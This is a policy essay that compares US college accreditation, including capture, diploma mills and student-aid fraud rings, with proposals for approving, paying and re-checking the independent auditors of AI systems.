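Competition seems more likely to help when the overseer enforces a firm minimum. Accreditors can then compete on price, speed and expertise, but not by passing colleges that should fail. The Department would find it difficult to enforce such a minimum because the law bars it from prescribing accreditors' standards for student achievement. The designers of AI assurance don't have to adopt the same restriction on their overseer.

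### Who could approve AI assessors

National accreditation bodies can already approve certifiers of AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, supplements the general international standard for management-system certifiers. It sets requirements for bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. Before accrediting a certifier, the national body examines its procedures and staff and normally watches its auditors work at a client's premises.

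Observing a certifier's audit handles the entry problem better than a waiting period does. The certifier still needs a first client willing to hire it before it is approved, but one observed audit can reveal more than two years of meeting minutes can. The approval covers judging how a company manages AI, but not finding faults in a model.

The EU's AI Act uses "notified bodies", which are private or public assessors that a national authority approves and then reports to the European Commission. An applicant must list the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. It must be independent of the systems' makers, carry liability insurance and have enough expertise on its own staff to check any work it contracts out. An accreditation certificate is optional, but the Commission and other member states have two weeks to object to an applicant that holds one and two months to object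 to an applicant that relies on other evidence.

Notified bodies will have less work than their prominence in the law suggests. For most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, including hiring software, the maker does the assessment. An outside check is mainly required for certain biometric systems whose makers have not fully applied official standards, and for products such as medical devices that already needed one under other laws. Existing medical-device assessors can take on devices that contain AI once an authority has checked that they meet some further requirements, including on expertise. These assessors resemble the accreditors that added online degrees to their scope. They know medical devices well but may not know how a learning system fails.

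Training assessors takes much longer than setting a legal date for compulsory assessment, and Europe was slow to prepare. The rules on notified bodies began to apply in August 2025. That November the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk requirements, partly because countries were late in designating authorities and assessors and the technical standards were unfinished.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI that would accredit auditors in tiers. The tiers could limit which audits each auditor is approved to do, as the scope of recognition does for college accreditors. If the tiers followed the four AI Assurance Levels, a new auditor could start at level 1 and earn approval for level 2 later. Approval for levels 3 and 4 would have to wait until someone knows how to carry out those audits.

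A California bill, SB 813, took a different approach as introduced in 2025. It would have the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications, based on each organization's plan for keeping risks acceptable. A developer with a certificate would gain a defense against some lawsuits over injuries. That reward is valuable, closer to federal student aid than anything else on offer to AI developers, so choosing the organizations well would matter more. Writing a good plan is also easier than carrying it out, so the attorney general would need some way to observe applicants at work.

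Congress could instead rely on public employees. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the major federal proposals had become law by early December. Government evaluators would not compete for clients, but the government would still have to find people with the right skills and decide how to test those skills. The evaluators might also face political pressure over their findings, as Kendrick Babcock did over the federal college ratings of 1911.

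| Route | Who approves the assessor | Main evidence of competence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | National accreditation body | Staff, procedures and an observed audit | In use |
| EU notified bodies | National authority, subject to objections | Accreditation certificate or other documents | In law, with delays |
| Frontier auditors | Proposed "auditor of auditors" | Not settled | Proposal |
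| California's SB 813 | Attorney general | Plan for keeping risks acceptable | Bill introduced in 2025 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government employs the evaluators | Not settled | Discussion draft |

### A checklist for the first AI auditors

An overseer that starts approving AI auditors will have no experienced applicants to compare with the new ones. It also cannot learn much from an auditor's first few verdicts. Suppose, for illustration, that one AI system in 20 has a serious fault. An auditor that approved every system would still have a 36 percent chance of a perfect record after 20 clients. The overseer needs evidence that distinguishes this auditor from a careful one before customers depend on either.

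1. Define the scope narrowly. "Customer-service assistants that cannot issue refunds or change accounts" is a scope that an overseer can test. "AI systems" is not.
2. Give every applicant the same practical exam. The overseer could build an assistant with ten hidden faults, such as revealing one customer's address to another, and a second version without them. Applicants should find most of the faults in the first and raise few false alarms about the second. People who already test AI systems should try the exam beforehand, because a low score might mean that the exam is bad.
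3. Examine the people who will do the work. An applicant could win approval with two well-known experts and then send recent graduates to every client. The approval should name the skills that each audit team must have.
4. Watch the first three audits from start to finish, including the meeting at which the auditor decides. For one of them, have a second applicant audit the same system separately. If they disagree on something important, at least one of them is wrong, and the overseer can find out why.
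5. Count a well-argued refusal as experience. No applicant should need to approve a client in order to win approval itself.
6. Limit the number of clients, perhaps to five in the first year, and raise the limit only after reviewing the completed audits. The Education Department can already do this when an accreditor moves into a type of program it has never assessed.
7. Make the first approval provisional, and print that word on every certificate the auditor issues. It should expire after 18 months unless the overseer renews it. If the overseer falls behind with its reviews, it can extend the approval for existing clients but should not let the auditor take new ones.
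8. Require a new exam for each new deployment mode. An auditor who has tested only chat assistants should have to find planted faults in a system that takes actions before certifying one, even if the same company makes both.
9. Publish each decision with its reasons, including refusals, and the auditor's exam results. Buyers could then compare auditors on something other than price, which is what competition would need in order to raise standards.

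## Keeping assessors independent of those they assess

An auditor can pass every exam its overseer sets and still go easy on a client whose fees it needs. College accreditors face several pressures of this kind. Colleges pay them and supply most of their board members, professional associations lend some of them staff and offices, and a college that dislikes a verdict can sue or look for another accreditor. These pressures differ, though people often call them all capture, and a rule that relieves one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

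### Dues paid by members

An accreditor with 200 members can usually afford to lose one college's dues, but it is more vulnerable when all its members want the same thing. If it proposed a common final exam for every online course, each college would have to pay for the exam, and they could all object together. Dues therefore probably influence an accreditor's standards more than its verdict on any one college. A company that owns many colleges is an exception, because if it owned 20 of the 200, it could threaten to withdraw a tenth of the membership at once.

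The argument for dues is that somebody has to pay accreditors, and that government funding would make them depend on officials instead. Accreditors also typically charge by a published schedule, so a college can't offer a higher fee for a more favourable report. The evidence against dues is mostly inferred from incentives. Nearly all accreditors rely on dues, so there is no obvious group funded another way to compare them with.

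### Boards drawn from the assessed colleges

Up to six-sevenths of an accreditor's deciding body can come from colleges. A dean voting on whether to punish a college this year may have its president as a reviewer in a few years, and might reasonably hope that showing patience now will earn the same in return. Accreditors make members stand aside when their own college comes up, but that doesn't address their sympathy for other colleges.

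The usual defence of peer review is that only peers can do the job. America First Policy Institute's *The New Accreditation Rules Explained*, which supports the new federal rule, says peer review rests on the idea that a field can be so specialized that only its own experts can maintain its quality. This is persuasive for some questions. A chemist can tell whether a chemistry degree leaves out something essential, and a member of the public probably can't.

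Several negotiators argued that people other than peers also have useful expertise, and the U.S. Department of Education agreed. From July 2027, an institutional accreditor will no longer need academics or administrators on its review teams and boards, and a programmatic accreditor will no longer need educators, practitioners or employers. All team and board members must be competent for their roles, and the one-in-seven minimum for public members stays.

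The rule also bars members of the body that sets standards from voting in that body on standards that affect a college where they work or serve as a director. A general standard affects every college the accreditor covers. Read literally, the rule would leave only three eligible voters on a 21-member commission if the other 18 came from colleges it accredits. The Department may well intend something narrower, such as a ban that covers only standards that matter especially to one college, but accreditors will need to find out before July.

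### American InterContinental University

In 2009 the Higher Learning Commission approved a college even though its peer reviewers had found the problem, which makes the decision a good test of the argument for peers. The college, the for-profit American InterContinental University (AIU), had grown very quickly online during the federal trial, and the accreditor for the South had put it on probation from 2005 to 2007. AIU then applied to the Higher Learning Commission, which covered 19 states at the time.

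The commission's reviewers found that AIU was awarding nine credits for some five-week courses, and they called its credit policy "egregious". The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Decision to Accredit American Intercontinental University* made the finding public in December 2009. Nine credits normally represent about 270 hours of classes and homework, even in quarter credits, the smaller of the two units that American colleges use. A student would have to work 54 hours a week to complete that much in five weeks, for a single course.

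Inflated credits matter because federal aid depends on how many credits a student takes. A student who takes a course for nine credits can count as studying twice as much as one who takes the same course for four and a half, and can borrow more as a result. The student may then run out of aid, or finish a degree, having learned much less than their credits should represent.

The commission treated the credit policy as a fault that AIU could correct under supervision, so it granted accreditation and required AIU to deal with the problem afterwards. There is a reasonable case for this. AIU already had an accreditor, so a refusal would not have closed it or cut off its students' aid, and would have left the commission with no authority to make it change anything. The peer reviewers had also done their job by noticing a problem that an outsider reading the course catalog might have missed.

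But the commission had more leverage over AIU before the vote than it ever would again. It could have told AIU to fix the credits first and come back in six months. Since AIU had accreditation elsewhere, the delay would have done its students little harm.

The Inspector General concluded that the decision was not in students' interests and urged the Department to consider limiting, suspending or ending the commission's recognition. The news story *Accreditor Is Not in Imminent Danger of Losing Status* (2010) reported that such drastic action would not come soon, and the commission kept its recognition. At a House committee hearing in June 2010, *Statement of Kathleen S. Tighe* (2010) gave the Inspector General's account of how accreditors handled program length, and *Testimony of Sylvia Manning* (2010) gave the commission's side from its president.

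The dispute had more effect on federal rules than on the commission. According to NAICU's *Congressional Committees Focus on Program Integrity*, the Inspector General's criticisms, drawn from reviews of three regional accreditors, became the basis for a proposed federal definition of a credit hour. Later that year, the Department adopted a definition that roughly equates a credit with one hour of class and two hours of other work each week for a term, or an equivalent amount of work.

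AIU also kept its approval, and the Higher Learning Commission's *Statement of Accreditation Status* (2025) lists it as continuously accredited since January 2009. For AIU's full review in 2024, Veterans Education Success' *Third-Party Comment on American InterContinental University System* (2024) passed on complaints from student veterans and urged the commission to make the university show that it met the standards. These complaints came 15 years after the original decision, so they can't establish whether it was wrong.

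It is also hard to say whether capture explains that decision, because a commission eager for a large new member would have acted the same way as one that sincerely thought supervision worked better than refusal. The case does show that finding a fault and deciding what to do about it are separate tasks, and peers may be the best people for the first but not the second. An accreditor could keep academics on its visiting teams and give more of the votes to people who don't work for colleges.

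### Ties to trade associations

Colleges mostly want their accreditor to require less, but a professional association may want it to require more, because longer and more expensive training limits the number of new competitors. Suppose an association of therapists persuades its accreditor to replace a two-year master's degree with a three-year doctorate. Existing therapists face less competition for a while, students pay for an extra year, and patients may wait longer and pay more. The change could still be worth it if the extra year makes therapists noticeably better.

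Blake (2026), in *New Rule Changes the Future of Programmatic Accreditation*, reports that policy experts largely agree that trade groups have too much influence over some accreditors and that this drives up what students spend in time and money. They disagree about whether the new rule will help. The old rule let an accreditor share staff, equipment and offices with a related association if it met certain conditions, such as paying a fair market price for its share. The new one:

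- bans shared staff, services, equipment, facilities and computer systems from July 2027, and offices in the same building from July 2028;
- stops an accreditor from asking a related association for feedback on its standards or decisions, or from sharing such feedback with it;
- makes the accreditor disclose its relationships with such associations prominently on its website;
- forbids it to restrict entry to an occupation, for example by raising the degree required, unless it gives the Department clear and convincing evidence that the public needs the restriction, that the benefits outweigh the costs and that nothing milder would do.

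Accreditors have started to comply. The American Veterinary Medical Association and its accrediting council announced in November that they would become fully separate, and the Association of Theological Schools plans to split from its accrediting arm.

One defence of these ties is that a small accreditor can charge its members less if it borrows an association's computers and accountants. NAICU's *Washington Update* predicted that the separation rules would significantly disrupt some accreditors, especially programmatic ones. Some negotiators of the rule said that accreditors in some places would struggle to find another office, and that separate floors of a large building should be enough. The Department was not persuaded, but gave accreditors the extra year to move.

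The ban on feedback is harder to defend than the ban on shared staff. A veterinary accreditor ought to find out whether new graduates can operate safely on a dog, and the main veterinary association is an obvious group to ask. The accreditor could survey individual veterinarians instead, which would cost more but might get more honest answers than asking the association's committee. A better rule might have allowed the association to comment in public, as anybody else can, and banned only private advice.

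### The threat to leave

A college can also pressure its accreditor by threatening to move to a laxer one. The existing rule makes this difficult. A college needs the Education Secretary's approval to change accreditor, and generally can't get it if in the past two years it has lost its accreditation, been on probation or been ordered to show why it should stay accredited. There are exceptions for colleges whose accreditor treated them unfairly.

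The new rule removes the prior approval and the automatic two-year bar. The Secretary will presume that a college has reasonable cause for switching accreditors unless the Department finds that the college is trying to evade the law, escape oversight, obtain aid by misrepresentation or otherwise undermine the aid programs. The college must announce the change on its website within ten business days and make reasonable efforts to tell current students and recent graduates. Accreditors must help develop common forms for colleges that want to switch.

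A college can also hold two accreditations at once, and the rule for this is looser still. Neither probation nor the loss of an accreditation will by itself make a college's reasons for wanting a second one unreasonable. Suppose an accreditor puts a college on probation in September for having too few nursing instructors. The college could apply to a second accreditor in October, gain approval the following year, name the second accreditor as its route to federal aid, and then leave the first. Officials could stop this if they concluded that the college was escaping oversight, but the college would say that it had found an accreditor better suited to its mission, and the rule was written to encourage changes made for that reason.

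The Higher Education Act still sets one firmer barrier. A college generally can't take part in the aid programs for two years after it loses accreditation for cause, or after it withdraws from accreditation while facing a show-cause or suspension order. Probation doesn't trigger this ban, so a weak college has good reason to leave its accreditor before it faces such an order.

The Department does not expect a race to the bottom, because every accreditor must still meet the federal criteria. It also argues that competition would let it be tougher on accreditors. When one accreditor covers a whole profession, officials hesitate to withdraw its recognition because doing so would severely disrupt the education of that profession's students. This is the Department's best argument, but it depends on the alternatives being stricter than the accreditor that officials want to remove.

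The U.S. Department of Education's research is less convincing. The Department concedes that too few colleges have switched accreditors to allow a rigorous study, so it relies on studies of other markets. One is a 1999 economic model by Alessandro Lizzeri, in which a monopoly certifier reveals little and competing certifiers reveal more. The model assumes that certifiers can commit to honest disclosure, so it leaves out the problem of clients pressuring their assessors. Another is a 2003 paper by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, who found that hygiene grade cards improved restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles. But county inspectors awarded those grades, and restaurants could not choose their inspectors. The paper is good evidence for publishing detailed results, which accreditors could do without competition.

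So the same rule makes accreditors more independent of trade associations and, probably, more dependent on colleges. The Department sees no contradiction because it thinks the main harm comes from accreditors that demand too much. Requiring a doctorate where a master's degree would do is a fair example. Someone more worried about cases like AIU, where the accreditor demanded too little, would have tightened the rules on colleges switching accreditors instead of regulating the veterinarians' office lease.

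### Fear of lawsuits

A college that loses its accreditation has a strong reason to sue, because it may not survive otherwise. Students who relied on an overly generous approval can rarely sue. An accreditor with a small budget and one lawyer could therefore find that being too lenient costs much less than being too strict.

The Professional Massage Training Center, a small school in Missouri, sued its accreditor for refusing to renew its accreditation. In 2014 a federal judge ordered the accreditor to restore the school's accreditation and pay more than $400,000 in damages. An appeals court reversed the decision the next year and said courts should give accreditors considerable deference. The accreditor won, but only after years of legal bills, and other accreditors almost certainly noticed.

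The defence is that colleges need protection too. A private body that can close a college should have to justify its decisions to a judge, particularly if its board includes the college's competitors. The law already requires a college to try arbitration before it sues over the loss of accreditation. Penn Hill Group says that under the new rule, the arbitrator's decision binds the two sides only if both agree. An accreditor that wins in arbitration may therefore have to defend its decision again in court.

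The rule also states that federal recognition gives accreditors no immunity from antitrust law. The Justice Department took that position in December 2025 in Lincoln Memorial University's suit against the American Veterinary Medical Association. Antitrust liability should deter accreditors from protecting a profession's income. It may also make them nervous about raising a standard for good reasons, since colleges that fail to meet it could call the change anticompetitive. There is little direct evidence of how often such fears change a decision, because accreditors are unlikely to record that they approved a bad college to avoid a lawsuit.

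### Can the government capture an accreditor?

An accreditor also depends on the officials who recognize it. Turner (2026), in *Trump proposed a 'secret weapon' to police colleges*, traces the new rule to a 2023 campaign speech where Donald Trump promised to reclaim universities from what he called the radical left. Spitalniak reports that accreditors must now consider each college's policies on academic freedom and intellectual diversity, and may not enforce diversity requirements that the administration considers illegal. According to Insight Into Academia's *ED Continues Push to Break Up Accreditation 'Monopolies'*, the American Association of University Professors objects because it believes the real aim is to let the government decide what colleges teach and who teaches it.

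The Department answers that the rule respects Congress's ban on prescribing standards because it sets only the conditions for recognition, such as consistent and lawful procedures. It also argues that accreditors were already forcing an unlawful ideology on colleges, and that requiring them to be neutral between viewpoints takes politics out of accreditation.

The legal answer does not fit the whole rule. Requiring an accreditor to examine whether a college gives priority to intellectual diversity dictates the subject of one of its standards, even if the accreditor can choose the wording. The other answer is stronger. FIRE's *The good, the bad, and the vague in the new college accreditation rule* says that federal rules used to leave accreditors substantial freedom, and that most accreditors adopted standards on free speech voluntarily. But FIRE, which campaigns for free expression, also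 says its experience supports complaints that accreditors failed to enforce those standards. It expects the rule to strengthen protections for speech in some places and cause problems in others.

Officials do not make accreditors independent by imposing political views, even if the accreditors had been imposing different ones. The rule also states that a recognized accreditor is not entitled to remain recognized. The Department says this will protect it if a rejected accreditor sues, but it will also make it harder for accreditors to refuse improper requests from officials.

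An overseer with enough power to stop colleges from pressuring an accreditor can also pressure the accreditor itself. No system can avoid this risk entirely, but limiting the overseer to questions of method helps. The overseer of AI auditors should be able to demand a list of each auditor's clients or order a second team to repeat an auditor's tests. It should not be able to tell auditors which political opinions a chatbot must express to pass.

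### The environmental auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay assessors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The more polluting plants there have to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years.

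They took 473 plants and chose about half at random for the new system. It changed several things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a negotiated one from the plant.
3. A separate technical team went back to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and measured the same pollutants again.
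4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to those of the second team.

The other plants carried on as before, and their audits were nearly worthless. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

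Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut theirs. Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time. They reported truthfully on the plants assigned to them but kept understating pollution at the plants that had hired them, so incompetence can't have been the main problem.

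The changes together produced these results, but the trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, pooled fees, re-checks and pay for accuracy, because the plants in the new system got all four. Pay for accuracy started a year later than the rest, but comparing the two years can't isolate its effect, because auditors were also learning how seriously the researchers took the re-checks. The fixed fee was also higher than what plants usually paid, so some of the improvement may have come from auditors being able to afford to do the work properly.

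A government that copied only the cheapest part, paying auditors from a pool but never re-checking their work, could not cite Gujarat as evidence for its approach. Its auditors would have no reason to please the client, but they would also have little reason to inspect anything in person.

Some features of the trial would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. The law required plants to admit an auditor, each pollutant had a numerical limit, and a second team could measure the same chimney within days. Accreditors could re-check a few things, such as whether a college's graduates have the jobs it reports, but they could not easily re-check a judgment about whether its faculty have enough say in the curriculum.

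### Who should pay AI auditors?

AI auditing today looks more like the old system in Gujarat than like college accreditation, because a developer usually picks its own assessor. It can choose an auditor known for lenient reports, decline to renew a contract after a harsh one, or offer the auditor a larger consulting job. Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Issues Final Rule to Strengthen Oversight of Health Care Accrediting Organizations* describes Medicare's new restrictions on the consulting that accreditors of hospitals and other health care providers may sell. An AI auditor has the same conflict of interest when a company pays it to help prepare for an audit and then to conduct it.

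Each way of paying auditors has its own costs.

| Who pays and who chooses | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does both, with limits on an auditor's income from one client and on consulting | Easy to start, and auditors compete on skill | The developer can still shop around, and a small market may make the limits impossible to meet |
| Developers pay into a pool, and an overseer assigns the auditor | The developer can't dismiss an auditor over a harsh report | Somebody has to run the pool, and each new auditor needs months to learn the systems and gain security clearance |
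| The government pays | No income from developers at all | Taxpayers bear the cost, and officials may cut the budget or press for convenient findings |
| Insurers pay and choose | The payer loses money if the auditor misses a fault | Insurers have little interest in harms they don't cover, or in losses far above the policy's limit |
| Donors pay | Independence from both developers and officials | Money is scarce, and the developer still decides what the auditor can see |

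Assessors can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR has said that it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. A developer that doesn't fund an assessor can still refuse to let it test the next model, which may be nearly as bad as losing income for an assessor that wants to stay relevant. Changing who pays will therefore do little unless someone other than the developer also guarantees access. In college accreditation, federal student aid secures that access because colleges must be accredited for their students to receive it.

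AI auditors could copy the re-checks from Gujarat more easily than accreditors can. If the developer preserves the exact version that the auditor tested, a second team can rerun a random fifth of the tests and compare the results. Auditors should earn a bonus for agreeing with the second team. Paying them for each fault they find would lead them to report faults that aren't there. The second team should also write some tests of its own, because two teams using the same weak tests would agree while missing the same faults.

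A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could also ruin a small auditor with lawsuits, even without winning one. A law could protect auditors who report their findings honestly and with reasonable care, though a developer harmed by an honest but mistaken report might then have no remedy.

### When one developer supplies 30 percent of the income

Suppose an auditor earns $20 million a year, including $6 million from one developer. Ending that contract would save the auditor $3 million a year in costs, so the other $3 million goes toward rent, permanent staff and profit. The auditor hopes to keep the contract for three more years, which makes it worth $9 million.

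Its staff then find a serious fault a week before the developer's next release. They think there is a 40 percent chance that the developer will drop the auditor if they report it, compared with 10 percent if they say nothing. Reporting therefore costs the auditor an average of 30 percent of $9 million, or $2.7 million. If they hide the fault, there is a 10 percent chance that somebody finds out and the auditor loses other business worth $12 million, for an average loss of $1.2 million. On money alone, the auditor does better by $1.5 million if it keeps quiet.

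| Arrangement | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | Better for the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer supplies 30% of income | $2.7 million | $1.2 million | Hiding, by $1.5 million |
| Developer supplies 10% of income | $0.9 million | $1.2 million | Reporting, by $0.3 million |
| 30% of income, but re-checks raise the chance of discovery to 25% | $2.7 million | $3.0 million | Reporting, by $0.3 million |
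| An overseer assigns the auditor, and the developer can't drop it | None | $1.2 million | Reporting, by $1.2 million |

The numbers are invented, and plenty of auditors would report the fault even if it hurt them. But an overseer can't tell in advance which auditors would, so it should make sure they aren't worse off for reporting honestly.

Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm that gets more than 15 percent of its fees from one listed company or similar client for two years running needs an outside review of its work, and after five years it must normally give up the client. The auditor in this example would break even at about 13 percent, so a 15 percent limit would be slightly too high.

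A frontier AI auditor might not be able to meet a limit on the share of its income that comes from any one client. If five developers paid it equal fees, each would supply 20 percent of its income. It could also take on work for banks or hospitals that use AI, but people who can find a hidden fault in a frontier model may not have the skills a hospital needs. For frontier developers, then, assigning auditors from a pool, with regular re-checks, looks worth the extra cost. An auditor could serve a single three-year term, which is long enough to learn a developer's systems. Ruling out renewal would prevent the developer from using it as an incentive.

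Ordinary businesses that deploy AI are numerous enough for a simpler system. Each could choose its own approved auditor, but the auditor could not earn more than 10 percent of its income from any one client or sell advice to a client it audits, and its audits would be randomly re-checked. The auditor should also print the client's share of its income on the front of each report, so that a hospital deciding whether to rely on the report knows how much the auditor stood to lose.

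## Detecting fraud by colleges, students and assessors

A client can still fool an auditor who has no financial reason to please it. Accreditors' procedures rely on colleges describing themselves more or less honestly, and work best on colleges that are real but mediocre. Detecting fraud requires other checks, and the right one depends on who is deceiving whom.

| Who deceives whom | Example | Check that should catch it |
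|---|---|---|
| A fake college deceives students and employers | A website sells degrees and names an accreditor that does not exist | Looking up the college and the accreditor in official lists |
| A college deceives its accreditor | The college submits files on students it does not have | Unannounced contact with students and teachers, and comparison with outside records |
| Applicants deceive a college and the government | A ring enrolls people under stolen names to collect aid | Identity checks, records of coursework, and searches for patterns across applications |
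| An assessor deceives the people who rely on it | An accreditor or auditor approves a client without examining it | The overseer repeats part of the work |

### Diploma mills and invented accreditors

A diploma mill sells degrees that require little or no study. Careful buyers ask whether a college is accredited, so some mills invent an accreditor. In 2015, reporters found that Axact, a software company in Karachi, was running hundreds of websites, including some for fake schools and some for the fake accreditors that vouched for them.

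AI has made such websites cheaper to produce. In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Education (2025) warned students about fake colleges that use AI-generated content, fake videos and chatbots to persuade people to apply or pay fees. It also published a list of fake schools, some with names similar to those of real schools.

An invented accreditor is easy to expose because the Department publishes a list of the accreditors it recognizes. A student can check the list and then ask the accreditor whether it has approved the college, using contact details found somewhere other than the college's website.

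A lack of recognition or accreditation does not prove fraud. The Commission for Public Higher Education had no federal recognition when it accredited its first university, and some honest religious colleges never seek accreditation. As more new accreditors gain recognition, students will find it harder to tell a real accreditor from a fake one by its name alone.

Colleges have a duty not to misrepresent their accreditation to students and the public, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Clarification of the Appropriate Use of Terms "National" and "Regional"* (2026). That should deter a real college, which could lose federal aid, but it does little to deter someone running a fake college that is only a website.

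### Reagan National University

Official lists don't help when a genuine accreditor has approved a college with nobody in it. For example, the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools approved Reagan National University, in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, in 2017. By early 2020 the accreditor had federal recognition, so a student who checked those lists would have found nothing wrong.

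KUNC's *Education Accountability* (2020) recounts how reporters from USA Today and the Argus Leader, a Sioux Falls newspaper, investigated the university. At its two listed addresses, they found a name on a sign and dark offices, one mostly unfurnished, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Case of the Accreditation of the Nonexistent University*. They found no graduates either, although a Twitter post mentioned an honorary doctorate for a politician from Ghana. USA Today's *Despite collapsed colleges and an evidently fake school* says the investigation found no evident students or faculty. The university withdrew from accreditation days before the story ran, and its website was taken down.

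Reagan National may have taught students at some point. The reporters arrived at least two years after the approval, and a small college can lose all its students in that time. But an accreditor that had phoned a few students each year would have known when they left.

### Why documents and scheduled visits miss fabrication

Reviewers read a college's self-study for gaps and contradictions, but invented records may contain neither, because the same person wrote all of them. One training school for veterans allegedly gave California's approving agency elaborate files on students and graduates, some of them fake, and had prepared for officials to contact the people named. The school received over $11 million, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon. An assessor checking that a graduate exists therefore needs contact details from outside the college's file.

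Visits have a different weakness, which is advance notice. The New England accreditor's sample timetable gives a college two years' notice. That is sensible when the visitors want to meet trustees and read a long self-study, but it makes a visit much less useful for finding out whether students attend class on a normal day.

On a busy campus, people can tell whether students exist and attend class without anyone having to design or pay for checks. Visitors pass students in the corridors, see cars in the parking lot and can ask anyone in the cafeteria what they are studying. Teachers notice empty chairs and may notice if a different person takes the exam.

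Students at an online college may never have to appear in person, because admission, financial aid and teaching can all happen online, according to the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Student Aid Fraud Ring Assessment* (2013). The Los Angeles Times' *Online Students' Server Is Down When It Comes to Financial Aid* reports that the American Federation of Teachers, a union, warned in 2001 that an internet-based program was "much harder to audit than a traditional program".

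The union was right about what visitors could see, but online colleges also keep evidence that most classrooms don't. Their software can record every login, message and assignment, but it is difficult to connect those records to a real person. Federal rules let colleges confirm identity with a secure login and passcode. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Title IV of the Higher Education Act Programs* (2014) explains that this shows only that somebody is using the login the college issued at enrollment, not that the student enrolled under a real name or wants an education.

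### Rings that enroll absent students

Organized rings have used this gap to steal student aid. A ringleader gathers personal details, some stolen and some supplied by people who want a share of the money, and uses them to apply for aid and enroll at a college that admits almost anyone. The college deducts tuition and pays the rest of the aid to the supposed student. Rings often target community colleges because their low tuition leaves more to pay out, according to *FAFSA Fraud Detection Details Released* by NCAN, a network of groups that help students get to college.

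A speaker at the Education Department's Federal Student Aid conference said that by August 2011 the Department's Inspector General had 100 open cases against fraud rings and had helped prosecute 215 people since 2005. KBIA (2011) reported that investigators had recovered over $7 million from 42 rings, and that one college had just referred what might be 600 more rings, with as many as 10,000 participants.

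The Inspector General then tried to measure the problem nationally. Investigators built a filter from the patterns in known cases at 14 colleges and applied it to everyone who received federal aid in the award years 2009 to 2012. It flagged 85,000 people, who had received a total of $874 million. Using a second model of how likely each person was to belong to a ring, the investigators estimated a probable loss of $187 million. The number of suspects rose by 82 percent, from 18,719 in the first year to 34,007 in the last.

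Investigators had chosen the 14 colleges because they already suspected fraud there, which could have inflated the estimate. To check, they tried the second model on a much larger college where they knew of less fraud, and the model's predictions matched the known cases. The estimate covered only one type of fraud ring, so the full loss was probably higher.

Some aid officers thought the government was exaggerating. *Critics Assail Government's Response to Student Aid Fraud* (2014), from AACRAO, the association of college registrars, compares the $187 million with $546 billion in aid over the same four years, or about 34 cents in every $1,000. The comparison is a fair measure of the harm to taxpayers, but it leaves out the people whose identities the rings stole.

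### Losses and identity checks in 2025 and 2026

The U.S. Department of Education said in 2025 that nearly $90 million in aid had gone to fraudsters, including more than $30 million paid to dead people and more than $40 million to companies that used bots posing as students. By November 2026 the FBI knew of 830,000 fraudulent aid accounts and more than $130 million in thefts, according to ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026). The thefts average about $157 an account, far less than a typical grant, so most of the accounts probably never received any money.

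California's figures show a similar gap between attempts and losses. *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026) reports that 31.4 percent of applications to the state's community colleges in 2024 were fraudulent, but that the colleges lost only about $13 million in state and federal funds. They seem to have stopped most of the fakes before paying them. Even so, a fake student may take the last place in a class that a real student needs. Identity theft also leaves people with debts. One man in Wisconsin learned from an investigator that somebody had enrolled him in college and applied for about $10,000 in loans in his name.

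The Department also says it prevented more than $1 billion of fraud in 2025. This figure deserves more caution because the Department did not explain in its announcement how it calculated it. If officials counted every blocked application at its full value, the total would include fake applications that colleges would have caught anyway and applications from honest people who gave up.

Identity checks began well before these losses. Starting with the 2013–14 application cycle, applicants flagged by a statistical model had to show photo identification at their college or to a notary. But the Department says that during the Biden administration, colleges were checking less than 1 percent of students. In June 2025, the Department told colleges to check about 125,000 first-time applicants in person or on a video call, Higher Ed Dive reported.

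On April 26, 2026 the Department moved the first check into the aid application itself. Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) describes four categories:

- Low-risk applicants notice no difference.
- For moderate-risk applicants, the college receives a warning and can decide whether to check further.
- High-risk applicants must show government identification and take a picture on a live camera. If they can't, the Department rejects the application until the college confirms who they are.
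- The Department rejects highest-risk applications immediately, and these applicants have to prove their identity to the college.

Officials also screened applications received before the launch and flagged about 300,000 of them. In June the House of Representatives voted 249 to 172 for a bill that would make screening mandatory and require an in-person or live video check before a flagged applicant receives aid. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

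NCAN reports that the vast majority of forms flagged in a test of the new system were fraudulent. But even a small error rate can affect many people. If 95 percent of those 300,000 applications were fraudulent, the other 15,000 would belong to honest students.

Federal Student Aid's *Real-Time FAFSA Fraud Detection and Identity Confirmation* (2026) describes some practical obstacles for those students. The camera check works only on a phone or tablet, though applicants can borrow one, and they must finish it in one sitting. Students in prison and students at foreign colleges are not exempt, so a prisoner without access to a phone will have to sort out the rejection through the college. Officials said in 2013 that they would watch for signs that identity checks were deterring legitimate students, and the same concern now applies to a much larger program.

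Colleges must also help any flagged student they have admitted, and must repay aid that went to a fraudster even if they had no warning. This gives them a strong reason to check carefully, but also a reason to delay an honest student whose papers look unusual.

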